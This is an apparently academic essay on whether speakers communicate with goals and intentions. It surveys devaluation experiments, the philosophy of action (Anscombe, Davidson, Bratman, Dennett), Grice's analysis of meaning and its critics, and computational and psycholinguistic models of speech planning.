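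A speaker who keeps asking for something after it has become unpleasant may still have an end. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which rats that had been ill once after earning a sugar solution kept pressing the lever for it unless they had since tasted it again. In other experiments, illness reduced the action even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends partly on how close the action is to the reward. When their own rats had to perform two actions in a row, a single illness immediately reduced the second action, which was closer to the reward, but reduced the first only in rats that had tasted the solution again. Similarly, a parrot that has been ill after drinking juice might correctly predict that saying "juice" will bring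 juice and still ask for it, because it hasn't yet found out how nasty juice now tastes.

### Anscombe's question

*Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes responses that associations can explain from purposive actions, which require a *rationalising* explanation. Such an explanation shows what made the action sensible for the agent. The paper adds that people generally assume, without evidence, that all purposive actions are of one kind. Philosophers have given quite different accounts of what a rationalising explanation involves.

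In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for a reason for acting. If somebody asks a man why he is humming and he says "I didn't know I was", the question doesn't apply and the humming was not intentional. The question does apply if he says "No particular reason", even though he has no reason to give. Anscombe also thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves.

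In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump. He operates the pump to fill a house's tank with water that someone has contaminated, and he fills the tank to poison the people who live there. Each action is a means to the next. Diogenes' request to Alexander and a request for a drink have the same kind of order.

For Anscombe, the series describes an order in what the man is doing, and he does not have to go through the steps in his mind before he starts pumping. Her account therefore requires speakers to know what they are doing and how it serves their aim, but not to have planned the sentence. She also did not restrict intentions to those who can answer the question, pointing out that we say what a cat is up to when it crouches and creeps towards a bird.

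This makes it harder to say what is wrong with describing the recording parrot as asking in order to get juice. One possible answer is that the parrot still asked the morning after its illness, when getting juice no longer gave it a reason to ask. Devaluation works a little like Anscombe's question for animals that can't answer it, since it removes one possible reason for an action and shows whether the action depended on that reason.

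### Davidson's causes

Donald Davidson, who held that speakers always have a further purpose, argued in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, shows how naturally this account applies when people use technology. Somebody drives a car because she wants to get to a certain place and believes that driving is the best means of getting there. The woman outside the shop fits this pattern too.

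Davidson's distinctive claim was that the reason must also cause the action. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a guest wants to go home and believes that a yawn would persuade her husband to leave, but she yawns only because she is tired. Davidson argued that this yawn differs from one meant as a hint because her desire and belief did not cause it.

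Davidson himself saw that causation isn't enough, because a reason can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Suppose the same guest plans to say "I'm exhausted" as a hint, but the thought of being rude makes her so nervous that she blurts out the words before she has decided to speak. Her desire and belief caused the words, but she did not say them intentionally. Butterfill notes that philosophers therefore require an "appropriate" causal relation between intention and action, but that it has proved hard to say which relations are appropriate.

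Habits raise a different problem, because they can make people act against their intentions. Butterfill cites a cinema experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In another experiment he mentions, students who often went to their university's sports stadium raised their voices after seeing a picture of it, although they had no new wish to speak loudly. This suggests that a habit can control at least how loudly somebody talks.

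Anyone who says the popcorn eaters had a hidden intention to eat stale popcorn needs some evidence for it. Another reply is that the theory covers only intentional actions, but Butterfill calls this a hollow victory, because it reduces a bold claim about action to the claim that intentional actions come from intentions. A defender of the goal claim may be tempted to restrict it in the same way, by refusing to count a "fine, thanks" said out of pure habit as linguistic communication. The goal claim would then amount to little more than the claim that people who speak with an end have one.

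On Davidson's account, a speaker needs a desire and a belief about what her words will do, and these must cause her words in the right way. The predicting parrot comes close to meeting these conditions, but Davidson would have denied that it does, because he held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can interpret the speech of others. For the same reason, he would have denied that Dickinson's rats act on beliefs. But one can reject this theory of belief and still accept his view that reasons are causes.

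### Bratman's commitments

The predicting parrot works out what to ask for afresh each time. Suppose it says "juice" on a day when juice is still good, and its owner goes to the fridge. Meanwhile, the sun warms the cage, briefly raising the value of water from 6 to 11. Since 0.9 × 11 is 9.9, which is more than the 9 for "juice", the parrot calls out "water". When a cloud covers the sun, it calls out "juice" again. Its owner may well give up, because although each request is goal-directed, the parrot has not settled on anything.

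Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is not just a strong desire. A desire is one influence on what a person does, whereas an intention settles the matter unless something makes her reconsider it. People need to settle things because they don't have time to weigh everything at every moment, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

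Suppose a man in a busy café intends to order some juice to take with his tablets. His intention requires him to find a means. The waiter is at the other end of the room, so he has to decide whether to wave, wait or walk over to the bar. The intention also rules out options that conflict with it. He won't spend his last coins on a newspaper, even though he would like one, because then he couldn't pay for the juice. And he keeps track of whether he has succeeded. If the waiter brings milk, he says "Sorry, I asked for juice", and if a friend hands him a glass of juice, he stops trying to catch the waiter's eye.

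Repeating a request isn't enough to show an intention of this kind. The predicting parrot would also say "juice" again if nothing came, because its calculation would give the same result. There would be better evidence if the parrot kept trying to get juice when water became slightly more attractive, turned something down because it would later get in the way of getting juice, or tried something new when the word failed.

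Bratman's account requires more of a speaker than any of the tests on rats do, and some philosophers have used it to argue against the idea that chatbots have intentions. But it doesn't require a separate intention for each word. Bratman argues that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that. The man in the café may say "please" intentionally, although he had only decided to order juice.

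On this account, the goal claim entails the capacity claim only if having an end and choosing a means to it amounts to having an intention. The predicting parrot has an end and chooses a word as the means to it, but it may be unable to commit itself to anything for longer than a moment. If every speaker were like this parrot, the goal claim would be true, but the capacity claim would be false on Bratman's understanding of intentions.

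### Dennett's lower bar

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set a much less demanding standard. Someone takes what he called the *intentional stance* towards a thing if she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. The criterion does not also require that the right kind of internal state caused the behaviour.

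The predicting parrot easily meets this standard, and the recording parrot arguably does too. The recording parrot's owner can predict its requests very well by assuming that it wants juice and believes that saying "juice" will get it. She is wrong about only three requests, on the morning after the bad juice and shortly afterwards. Dennett treated the matter as one of degree. He allowed that one can take the stance towards a thermostat, although there is little to predict about a thermostat and one can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs.

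Many theorists object that Grice's analysis makes communication too mentally demanding. *Going Dennettian about Gricean communication* addresses this objection using Dennett's intentional stance, and argues that his approach is on the right track but needs a substantial adjustment and more detail. If having an intention means being predictable in a certain way, a speaker can have a complicated intention without going through a complicated process.

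List thinks many people will find Dennett's criterion "too interpretivist" because it suggests that agency depends largely on the observer. He prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view something as an intentional agent. By this standard, the recording parrot is a weaker candidate for agency, because we can explain everything it does by its stored numbers, including the three requests we get wrong if we assume it wants juice.

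Dennett's criterion makes premise 2 easier to accept, since we can often predict what a thing that regularly uses words to get results will do by treating it as an agent that wants those results. But this weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion. A speaker that has intentions only in this sense might still ask for juice the day after juice made it ill.

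## Grice's analysis: communicating by getting an intention recognised

The predicting parrot chooses a word to achieve an end, but it need not think about its owner's mind. To the parrot, saying "juice" could work like pressing a lever. Grice (1957) argued in *Meaning* that a person who means something gets results differently, by letting the hearer know what result she intends.

Butterfill's lecture *What is a communicative action?* gives the example of Ayesha, who waves at Ben to get him to come over. On Grice's analysis, Ayesha means that Ben should come over if she waves with three intentions:

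1. Ben is to come over.
2. Ben is to recognise that she intends him to come over.
3. His recognising this is to be at least part of his reason for coming.

Clause 1 states Ayesha's end and clause 2 states her means. Clause 3 connects them; without it, she would just have two unconnected intentions. Waving is her means of getting Ben to recognise what she wants. Her plan depends on the prediction that Ben will probably come if he knows she wants him to. If they have just quarrelled, knowing what she wants might keep him where he is, and Ayesha would do better to attract him another way, such as by holding up a cake.

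Statements work similarly. If Ayesha tells Ben that the train is late, she intends him to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. She relies on him to assume that she wouldn't want him to believe it unless it were true.

Ayesha's plan shows why Armstrong thinks such intentions require a capacity for "both meta-representation as well as means-to-end causal reasoning". She has to represent what Ben thinks about her intention and expect this thought to make him come over. Armstrong says only that she must have this capacity when she waves, not that she must reason step by step. Moore has proposed a less demanding version of communicative intentions.

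### Why there are three clauses

Grice distinguished two uses of the word "mean". If someone's spots mean measles, he has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural, and he wanted to explain the second.

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had tried to explain meaning by conditioning. On his theory, roughly, a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in an audience, and if speakers who have that attitude tend to produce the sign. Grice replies that many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and others have learned to infer that they are going to one, but putting on the coat doesn't *mean* that one is going to a dance. Stevenson also required the conditioning to come from the use of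 the sign in communication, but Grice points out that this makes the theory circular. Grice also complains that the theory can't explain what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion, which may differ from what the sign usually means.

Grice therefore turned to the speaker's intentions. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough, as one of his examples shows. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may intend a detective to suspect that man, but he hasn't told the detective anything. He doesn't want the detective to notice his intention, whereas a speaker does want the hearer to notice hers, which is why Grice includes clause 2.

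But people can also be open about their intentions without telling anybody anything. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, intending her to believe that John is dead and making no secret of it. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. Grice distinguished letting someone know something, as Herod and the child do, from telling them.

To find the difference, he compares a photograph with a drawing. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would have drawn the same conclusion if he had found the photograph lying in his room, so it hardly matters whether he recognises why the man showed it to him. If the man instead draws the scene, Mr X will learn little about his wife unless he realises that the man is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice says that only the drawing means something, and clause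 3 captures this difference.

Clause 3 also distinguishes requests from other ways of making people do things. Someone might get a miser to leave a room by throwing a pound note out of the window. The miser would go after the money whatever he thought the thrower's purpose was, so throwing it doesn't mean that he should leave, but pointing to the door does. Ayesha's cake would work like the pound note.

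The response must also be something that the hearer can control to some extent. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises that somebody has grunted to make him blush. He blushes because he recognises the grunter's intention, but Grice doubts that the grunt means anything, since the recognition has to be "a reason and not merely a cause". Ayesha's plan therefore treats Ben as someone who, like her, acts for reasons. If she also expects him to offer to carry her shopping once he has come over, that offer is not part of what her wave means.

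Grice later changed the responses in clause 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he decided in 1968 that a speaker gives an order to get the hearer to *intend* to do something, and makes a statement to get the hearer to think that the speaker believes something. This revision fits the case of the exam candidate who says "1066". She doesn't expect to teach the examiner the date, but she wants him to think that she believes it.

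### Doing without some of the clauses

Clause 3 seems too strong even for ordinary remarks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rachel sees an acquaintance approaching and asks Roger for the woman's name. He says "Rose", knowing that the name alone will jog her memory. He doesn't need his intention to be her reason for believing it, yet he has surely told her the name.

Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, gives a similar example. A friend loses track of him in a crowd, and he says "I am here." He wants his voice to show her where he is, and it does, whatever she thinks about his intentions. Recanati concludes that the utterance can be evidence in its own right, and that Herod may have communicated with Salome after all.

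Recanati also rejects clause 1. When two people both know that a claim is false, and know that they both know it, one of them can still assert it without intending to be believed. He suggests that a speaker need only intend to give the hearer *a reason* to believe certain things, such as that the speaker knows what she is talking about and wants to share what she knows. The reason need not be sufficient. If a friend keeps a bird, that is a reason to think she keeps an animal that can fly, but it is not sufficient for somebody who knows the bird is a penguin.

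On Recanati's version, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to believe something, and intends him to recognise this intention. She still needs metarepresentation and still chooses her utterance as a means. But she doesn't have to predict that recognising her intention will make the hearer believe or do anything, so she needs less means-end reasoning than Ayesha does.

### Plans with something hidden

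In 1964 the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that someone can satisfy all of Grice's clauses while hiding part of her plan. Suppose Ben wants to buy a house that his friend Ayesha thinks is damp. She paints a damp patch on the wall, knowing that he is watching through the window and that he thinks she hasn't seen him. Ben can see that the patch is fake, but he realises that she wants him to think the house is damp. He supposes that a friend would do this only if the house really was damp, so he believes that it is.

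Ayesha intended Ben to believe that the house was damp, to recognise this intention, and to believe it for that reason. But she didn't tell him that the house was damp, because she wanted him to think he had caught her trying to fool him. A fourth clause would exclude this case by requiring her to intend that he also recognise the intention in clause 2.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued that a speaker can always hide a higher-level intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells his example of a pianist who wants a visitor to leave and sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice that she knows he finds annoying. He is supposed to think that she expects the noise to drive him out, but to leave because he realises she wants him to go. She intends her wish to be part of his reason for leaving, as clause 3 requires, but she wants him to think she doesn't intend this.

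The definition could exclude this case by also requiring her to intend that he recognise this intention, but she could then plan a more elaborate trick. Before the visitor comes back, she gets a friend to warn him that she will *pretend* to rely on the noise while really intending her wish to be his reason. She then sings "Tipperary". The visitor thinks he has discovered an intention she wanted to hide, but she arranged the warning so that he would discover it. Each new clause seems to leave room for another deception, and a definition with infinitely many clauses would be useless for describing what people have in mind when they talk.

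### Stopping the regress

One solution is a single intention that refers to itself. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise her whole communicative intention, including this part of it, so nothing relevant is left to hide. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson objected that nobody could grasp such an intention. Usually, when one thought refers to another, we can replace the reference with that other thought's content. Here, the replacement would contain the same reference again, and so on without end.

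Recanati thinks this objection is hasty. Someone can understand "Peter believes what Mary said" without knowing what Mary said. In an example of Simon Blackburn's, a lover wants his beloved to know everything about him, including that he wants this. We understand his wish without listing the infinitely many things it covers, because the phrase "everything about him" picks them out. The difficulty is finding a similar general description for the intentions involved in communicating. "This very intention" won't do, because it expresses a thought only if one can identify the intention in some other way. Recanati therefore also looks for a solution without self-reference.

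Recanati's solution develops a suggestion by Grice, who regarded an infinite stack of intentions as an ideal limit that real speakers only approximate. Forming more of these intentions doesn't bring a speaker closer to the limit if she is hiding the last one, because openness depends on having no "sneaky" intention. Recanati therefore proposes that a speaker is open if she intends nothing inconsistent with the infinite stack. Ayesha meets this condition when she waves, because she isn't trying to hide anything from Ben. Recanati admits that this version also has counterexamples, but it has the advantage of not requiring ordinary speakers to have any extra thoughts.

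Schiffer proposed that the speaker's intentions must be *common knowledge*, meaning that she and the hearer both know about them, both know that they both know, and so on. Although this again looks like an infinite regress, the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that people don't need infinitely many thoughts to have common knowledge. It is enough that everybody learns something in a way that also lets them know that everybody has learned it. When Ayesha and Ben are looking at each other as she waves, each can work out as many levels of knowledge as they need, usually very few.

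Common knowledge seems a better requirement for successful communication than for meaning something. The woman who asks a passer-by in headphones whether the shop is open means her question, even though she has no common knowledge with him. One could reply that she only needs to intend to create common knowledge, but then speakers have to represent more than they do on Recanati's view.

In *Relevance* (1986), Sperber and Wilson distinguish two intentions. The *informative intention* is to make certain things manifest to an audience, meaning that the audience can perceive or infer them. The *communicative intention* is to make it mutually manifest to speaker and audience that the speaker has this informative intention. If Ayesha quietly opens the kitchen door so that Ben will smell the coffee and realise there is some, she has only the informative intention. If she catches his eye and holds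 up the pot, she has both.

"Manifest" is deliberately weaker than "known", since Ben may be able to infer many things about Ayesha's intentions that he never thinks about. The split also drops Grice's clause 3, so Ayesha's act can still count as communication when the steam from the pot is also evidence of coffee.

The pianist must represent several levels of thoughts about thoughts to deceive her visitor, but it doesn't follow that speakers who aren't deceiving anyone must do so too. On all of these accounts, they must still represent the hearer as recognising an intention, so the hidden-intention cases don't refute the recognition claim.

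### What Humpty Dumpty could not mean

If what a speaker means depends on her intentions, it may seem that she can mean anything she likes by any words. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you". When Alice says she doesn't know what he means, he replies that of course she doesn't, until he tells her, and claims he meant "There's a nice knock-down argument for you".

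A Gricean can answer that Humpty Dumpty didn't mean "a knock-down argument" when he first said "glory". One can't intend to do what one thinks is impossible, and he didn't think Alice could work out his intention from the word. If he had explained his use of the word beforehand, he could have meant a knock-down argument by it. A speaker's beliefs about what hearers can work out therefore limit what she can mean, whatever she has in mind. The ordinary meanings of words matter because speaker and hearer can both rely on them.

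Devitt, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, shows that Griceans have stated stronger and much weaker versions of this constraint. Grice wrote in one place that a person who intends to do something is sure that he will do it. Elsewhere, Grice required only that the person not know that he has no chance of success.

Devitt rejects even the weakest versions of the claim that people's beliefs about whether they can succeed limit what they can intend. A shipwrecked woman who believes that she can't possibly swim to the shore may still quite rationally intend to reach it, because she knows that she is sometimes wrong and she will certainly drown if she does nothing. Devitt thinks there is only a psychological tendency. Other things being equal, the less people expect to succeed, the less likely they are to form the intention. Humpty Dumpty could therefore intend to communicate with Alice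 in this way, though he probably wouldn't.

The swimmer does seem to be a counterexample to the claim that nobody can rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. But she has no better option, whereas Humpty Dumpty could have said "knock-down argument". If he wants Alice to understand him, "glory" is a poor choice, even if it isn't strictly impossible for him to intend that she understand it. A weaker constraint is therefore enough to make his claim implausible, though not to rule it out by definition.

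### The captured soldier

The American philosopher John Searle argued that Grice's account also leaves out something about language. He imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who wants them to think he is a German officer. The only German the soldier knows is a line of Goethe he learned at school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" (Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?). He says this to his captors, hoping they don't know German. He intends them to believe he is a German officer by recognising that he intends them to believe it.

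Searle denies that the soldier means "I am a German officer", because his words have nothing to do with officers. If Searle is right, Grice's intentions are not *sufficient* for meaning something, and an account of what people say must include what their words mean. But the example doesn't show that the intentions are unnecessary, so Grice could still be right that speakers communicate by getting an intention recognised.

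Grice replied that Searle's case, when described carefully enough, is not a counterexample. The answer depends on how the soldier expects his captors to reason. He might expect them to think, "That's German, so he is probably a German." The sound of German would then convince them, rather than their recognition of his intention, much as the photograph convinces Mr X. Alternatively, he might intend them to take the line to be German for "I am a German officer". Grice thought that a speaker in this position could mean what he wanted the hearer to take the words to mean. He gave the example of a little girl who is learning French and wrongly thinks that some French sentence means "Help yourself to a piece of cake." According to Grice, somebody who says the sentence to her in order to offer her cake does mean that she should help herself. This is plausible as an account of what the speaker means,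 though the sentence still means something else.

### One sound, two questions

In *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, Pavese and Radulescu challenge the claim that Grice's conditions are necessary. In their story, citizens and priests have separate languages, and neither group is allowed to know the other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language steals gold from a monastery in the dark and gets lost leaving, with two minutes to reach the entrance to the underground. Someone is coming towards him, but he can't tell whether it is a citizen or a priest.

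The same sequence of sounds means "Where is the access to the library?" in the priests' language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in the citizens'. Both the library and the chapel are near the underground, so directions to either will help him, and he makes the sounds. The other person is a priest and tells him where the library is.

Pavese and Radulescu argue that the thief has asked the priest about the library. But he didn't intend to ask that question in particular, because either question would have served his purpose. He also didn't want the priest to recognise his real plan, since this would have revealed that he knew both languages.

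They compare him to Jenny, a character in one of Bratman's examples. She plays a video game in which she wins by hitting either of two targets but loses if she hits both. The targets are hard to hit, so she fires at both at once. If she hits the left one, she hits it intentionally, although she didn't intend to hit that target in particular. Similarly, the thief can intentionally ask about the library without having specifically intended to ask about it.

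A Gricean might insist that the thief asked both questions, but the priest heard only one, and the thief would have been in trouble if the priest had recognised both. The same sounds could also express two incompatible orders, such as "Bring only champagne" and "Bring only water", and it seems wrong to say that somebody who used them in this way had contradicted himself. Replying that the thief asked nothing is hardly better, since he got a correct answer to a question that the priest had not misunderstood.

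It is more promising to say that the thief intended to ask one question or the other. Pavese and Radulescu object that people could have more complicated plans, involving three languages and rules about who may know which of them, and that inventing ever more complicated intentions to match is ad hoc. This objection seems weak, because a person with a complicated plan presumably does have complicated intentions. The harder problem for Griceans is that the priest doesn't recognise the thief's "one or the other" intention.

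Alternatively, the thief might have conditional intentions, such as the intention to ask about the library *if* the hearer is a priest. But the priest thinks that the thief simply intends to ask about the library, with no "if". He has attributed an intention that the thief doesn't have, so strictly speaking he hasn't *recognised* it. Pavese and Radulescu think that this is still the best way forward for Griceans, provided that they allow a hearer's attribution to be false. They also mention that Grice's analysis could be treated as an account of the function of meaning and speech acts, which would allow individual exceptions.

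Recanati discusses an even greater concession, that communicating may require only that the speaker's utterance *make manifest* a communicative intention. A speaker could do this without having the intention, since people can infer false things from good evidence. This would explain how the thief's question succeeds, but it would also weaken the recognition claim considerably, because an act of communication would no longer show that the speaker had the intention. Recanati notes that some people will deny that this is really communication, and leaves the dispute open.

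The thief's case is a problem for Grice's definition, but it doesn't cast doubt on the goal claim. The thief lacks an intention that matches what the hearer takes him to mean. But he makes the sounds to get directions, and he has thought carefully about how each possible hearer would interpret them, so his case can't show that someone could communicate without any means-end reasoning.

### How much of this has to be in the speaker's mind?

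Devitt objects more generally that Grice's intentions aren't psychologically real. He quotes one of Grice's later definitions, which has five clauses about what the hearer should think about what the speaker intended. It seems implausible that all of this goes through a person's mind when she asks for the salt. Grice denied that he wanted to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". But according to Devitt, if these occurrences don't happen, Grice's theory hasn't explained speaker meaning.

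Devitt proposes a simpler explanation, in which a speaker means something by expressing a thought, and the words get their meaning on that occasion from the thought that causes them. There need not be an audience, and if there is one, the speaker need not want it to understand. For example, Devitt mentions people who are bored by small talk and make a game of being cleverly indirect, which they may enjoy more if the other person misses the point. He concedes that "expressing a thought" remains partly unexplained, and hopes that research on how people produce language will help explain it.

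This is a serious alternative to Grice's account of *meaning*. But Devitt describes *communicating* as expressing a thought with the intention that the audience understand it. On his view, the bored wit means something but isn't trying to communicate it. So Devitt still requires communicators to have an intention about their audience, though a much simpler one than Grice requires.

Griceans usually answer the objection that the analysis is psychologically unrealistic by saying that the intentions are tacit. Grice thought that explicit plans to convey something were comparatively rare. We usually assume that a speaker intends what people normally convey with those words, and we use the context to settle doubts. If a man shouts for a "pump" at a fire, for example, we assume that he doesn't want a bicycle pump. We judge other actions in the same way. If a man has just put a cigarette in his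 mouth and reaches into his pocket, we assume that he is looking for a light, without supposing that he explicitly planned this first. Grice concluded that intentions in speech are very like other intentions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intentions must be conscious. But it mostly explains when we are justified in attributing an intention. A theory on which speakers reason about their hearers must also explain what the intention does when somebody speaks.

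In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grice held that reasoning doesn't have to consist of a series of explicit steps. His character Jill thinks, "Jack is an Englishman; therefore, he will be brave." If someone asks her why that follows, she might say that all the English are brave, or that they are brave when they have broken their crowns, as Jack has. She may be supplying that premise now rather than reporting one she had in mind all along. For Grice, reasoning is roughly the exercise of an ability to move from some thoughts to others in such a way that, if one had reasons for the first, one has reasons for the second.

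On this view, Ayesha can reason from "Ben is looking this way" to "I'll wave" without thinking about clauses 1 to 3. If someone asks her why she waved, she can say that she wanted Ben to see that she wanted him. But this answer is not very good evidence of what she was thinking before she waved, because she could give it even if the thought first occurred to her when she was asked. Grice noticed that philosophers explaining an obscure passage in their own work may similarly be deciding how to take the passage more than remembering what they meant.

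The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts Jill with a driver who swerves to avoid a child. The driver reacts instinctively, without reasoning, but he could have reasoned his way to the same action if the child had been further away, and he can justify it afterwards. The entry calls it at least "not implausible" that speakers are like Jill. If they are more like the driver, ordinary speech gives little support to the recognition claim, but it could still support the capacity claim, because the speaker could have worked out what to say.

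The entry also suggests that the reasoning might use states that represent the world as beliefs do but are not open to introspection. Grice's account would then still describe what produces speech, and it must claim more than that people generally say sensible things. If Ayesha tacitly relies on Ben's recognising what she wants, she should stop waving and call out when she sees that his eyes are closed. If she learns that he thinks a wave means "go away", she should try something else without waiting for a wave to fail. If speakers made no such adjustments, there would be little reason to think that tacit reasoning about hearers guided what they said.

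## Whether people plan what they say

If Ayesha works out, even tacitly, how to get Ben to recognise what she wants, her reasoning should affect which words she chooses and when she changes them. Some researchers have modelled how a speaker would reason from a goal to an utterance. Others have measured what people do just before and while they speak.

### Working back from an open door

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, start from the truism that people think about what they say and try to make that idea precise enough for a computer. They treat a speech act as an *operator*, an action described by its preconditions (what must hold before someone can perform it) and its effects. Walking across a room and making a request are both operators, so one plan can contain both.

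Suppose Ayesha reaches a closed door with her arms full of shopping, and Ben is standing beside it. A planner with Cohen and Perrault's operators would reason backwards from her goal:

1. The goal is that the door is open. If Ben opened it, the goal would be achieved.
2. Ben must be able to open the door, which he is, and he must want to, which he doesn't yet.
3. An act called CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to. Its precondition is that Ben believes Ayesha wants him to open the door.
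4. A REQUEST would give him that belief. Its preconditions are that Ayesha believes Ben can open the door, and believes that he thinks so too. Both hold, so she can begin here.

Ayesha makes the request, and if all goes well, the remaining steps follow in the opposite order. Her plan has much the same structure as Grice's three clauses, and Ben's recognition of what she wants is the step that gets the door opened.

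The model also explains some rules that Searle had listed separately for requests, such as the rule that it should not be obvious that the hearer is about to do the thing anyway. If Ayesha sees Ben reaching for the handle, she already believes that he wants to open the door, so her planning stops at step 2 and she has no reason to speak. This follows from planning in general, not from any rule specific to language. The model also allows for other ways of reaching the same goal. Ayesha could say "I want you to open the door", which states her wishes but gives Ben the same belief as a request would.

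Cohen and Perrault admit that CAUSE-TO-WANT makes persuasion look far too easy, because people often know what we want and still don't want to do it. The equivalent act for statements, CONVINCE, has a stranger flaw, since it allows a liar to come to believe her own lie because she sees that her hearer believes it.

Cohen wrote a program that could construct most of these plans, so a system can get from an end to a speech act by means-end reasoning. This doesn't show that people plan speech acts this way. Cohen and Perrault describe their theory as a competence theory, meaning that it describes the plans that could lie behind an utterance. They say that claims about how people actually arrive at such plans would need evidence. Their theory also doesn't cover the choice of words. Ayesha's plan would include making a request, but wouldn't specify whether to say "Could you get the door?" or just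 "The door!"

### "Blue" for a blue square

The Rational Speech Act model deals with how speakers choose words. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* explains it with a game in which a speaker must pick out one of three objects for a listener with a single word. The objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the words are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle".

The model begins with an imaginary *literal listener*, who chooses at random among the objects that fit the word. If she hears "circle", she always chooses the blue circle. If she hears "blue", she chooses each of the two blue objects with probability 1/2.

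The speaker favours words that would lead the literal listener to the right object. In the simplest version, the probability that he says a word is proportional to the probability that it would work. If he has the blue circle in mind, "blue" would work with probability 1/2 and "circle" with probability 1. Scaling these numbers so that they add up to 1 gives 1/3 for "blue" and 2/3 for "circle". The same calculation for each object gives:

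| Object the speaker has in mind | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Finally, a *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from the word to the object. Suppose she considers each object equally likely before she hears "blue". The probability that the speaker meant the blue square and said "blue" is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. For the blue circle it is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and for the green square 0. Dividing each by their total, 5/18, gives 3/5 for the blue square and 2/5 for the blue circle. She leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

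How strongly the listener favors the blue square depends on how consistently the speaker picks the most useful word. The model represents this consistency with a number, α, which is 1 in the calculation above. If α is 2, the speaker squares the probabilities before scaling them, and the listener gives the blue square a probability of 5/7. As α increases further, that probability approaches 1.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, who introduced the model in 2012, tested it by asking people online to bet on which word they would use or which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) write that the framework's predictions about human behaviour "consistently prove correct".

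Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, asked how much of this success came from the reasoning in the model. In about a third of Frank and Goodman's displays, the word fitted only one object, so anyone who knew the word could get the right answer. In about 40%, the objects were so alike that reasoning would not help. Reasoning about the speaker could identify the object in only about 17%. In three experiments of their own, Sikos and colleagues found that a literal listener model, which uses only the word's meaning and how much each object stands out, fitted people's answers as well as the model with reasoning did.

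They also discuss a replication with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, in which the pragmatic choice is always the green circle. Before hearing any meaningful word, only 12% of people expected the speaker to mean that object. The predictions below use these expectations as starting probabilities and set α to 1.

| Word heard | People who chose the green circle | Pragmatic listener predicts | Literal listener predicts |
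|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 64% | 38% | 29% |
| "circle" | 35% | 24% | 17% |

Sikos and colleagues call these results mixed, because most people who heard "circle" chose the blue circle, which stood out more. But the results support pragmatic reasoning more than that suggests, since in both cases people chose the green circle more often than a literal listener would. Their choices don't match the pragmatic listener's very well either. Setting α to 2 brings the second prediction to 34%, close to what people did, but brings the first only to 50%.

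Speakers did better than listeners in these games, usually picking informative words. But even if the model predicted their choices perfectly, that would not show that they had imagined a listener. With α set to 1, the model's formula for speakers amounts to counting how many objects each word fits and favouring words that fit fewer. Someone could follow this rule without thinking about the listener, or could have learned from experience which words tend to work, like the recording parrot. Goodman and Frank present such models in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* as a way to capture intuitions about pragmatic reasoning in numbers. A model can do this by predicting which word people choose, whatever process leads them to it.

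### From message to articulation

The psychologist Willem Levelt gave the standard account of that process in his book *Speaking* (1989). A speaker first works out what to convey and forms a *preverbal message*, which has content but no words. Then she finds words that fit the message, puts them into a grammatical order and retrieves their sounds. Finally, she says them aloud. At the door, Ayesha's message would be roughly that Ben is to open it, and the next stage would turn this into "Could you get the door?"

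In Levelt's model, a speaker also monitors herself. She can check a phrase internally before she says it, and listen to her own voice afterwards. The stages can overlap, so she may be saying the beginning of a sentence while still looking for the words to end it.

People need at least 600 milliseconds to go from an idea to starting to say a single common word, and about 1,500 milliseconds to prepare a simple sentence. But in conversation, the gap between one person's turn and the next averages about 200 milliseconds. So people must start preparing what to say while the other person is still talking.

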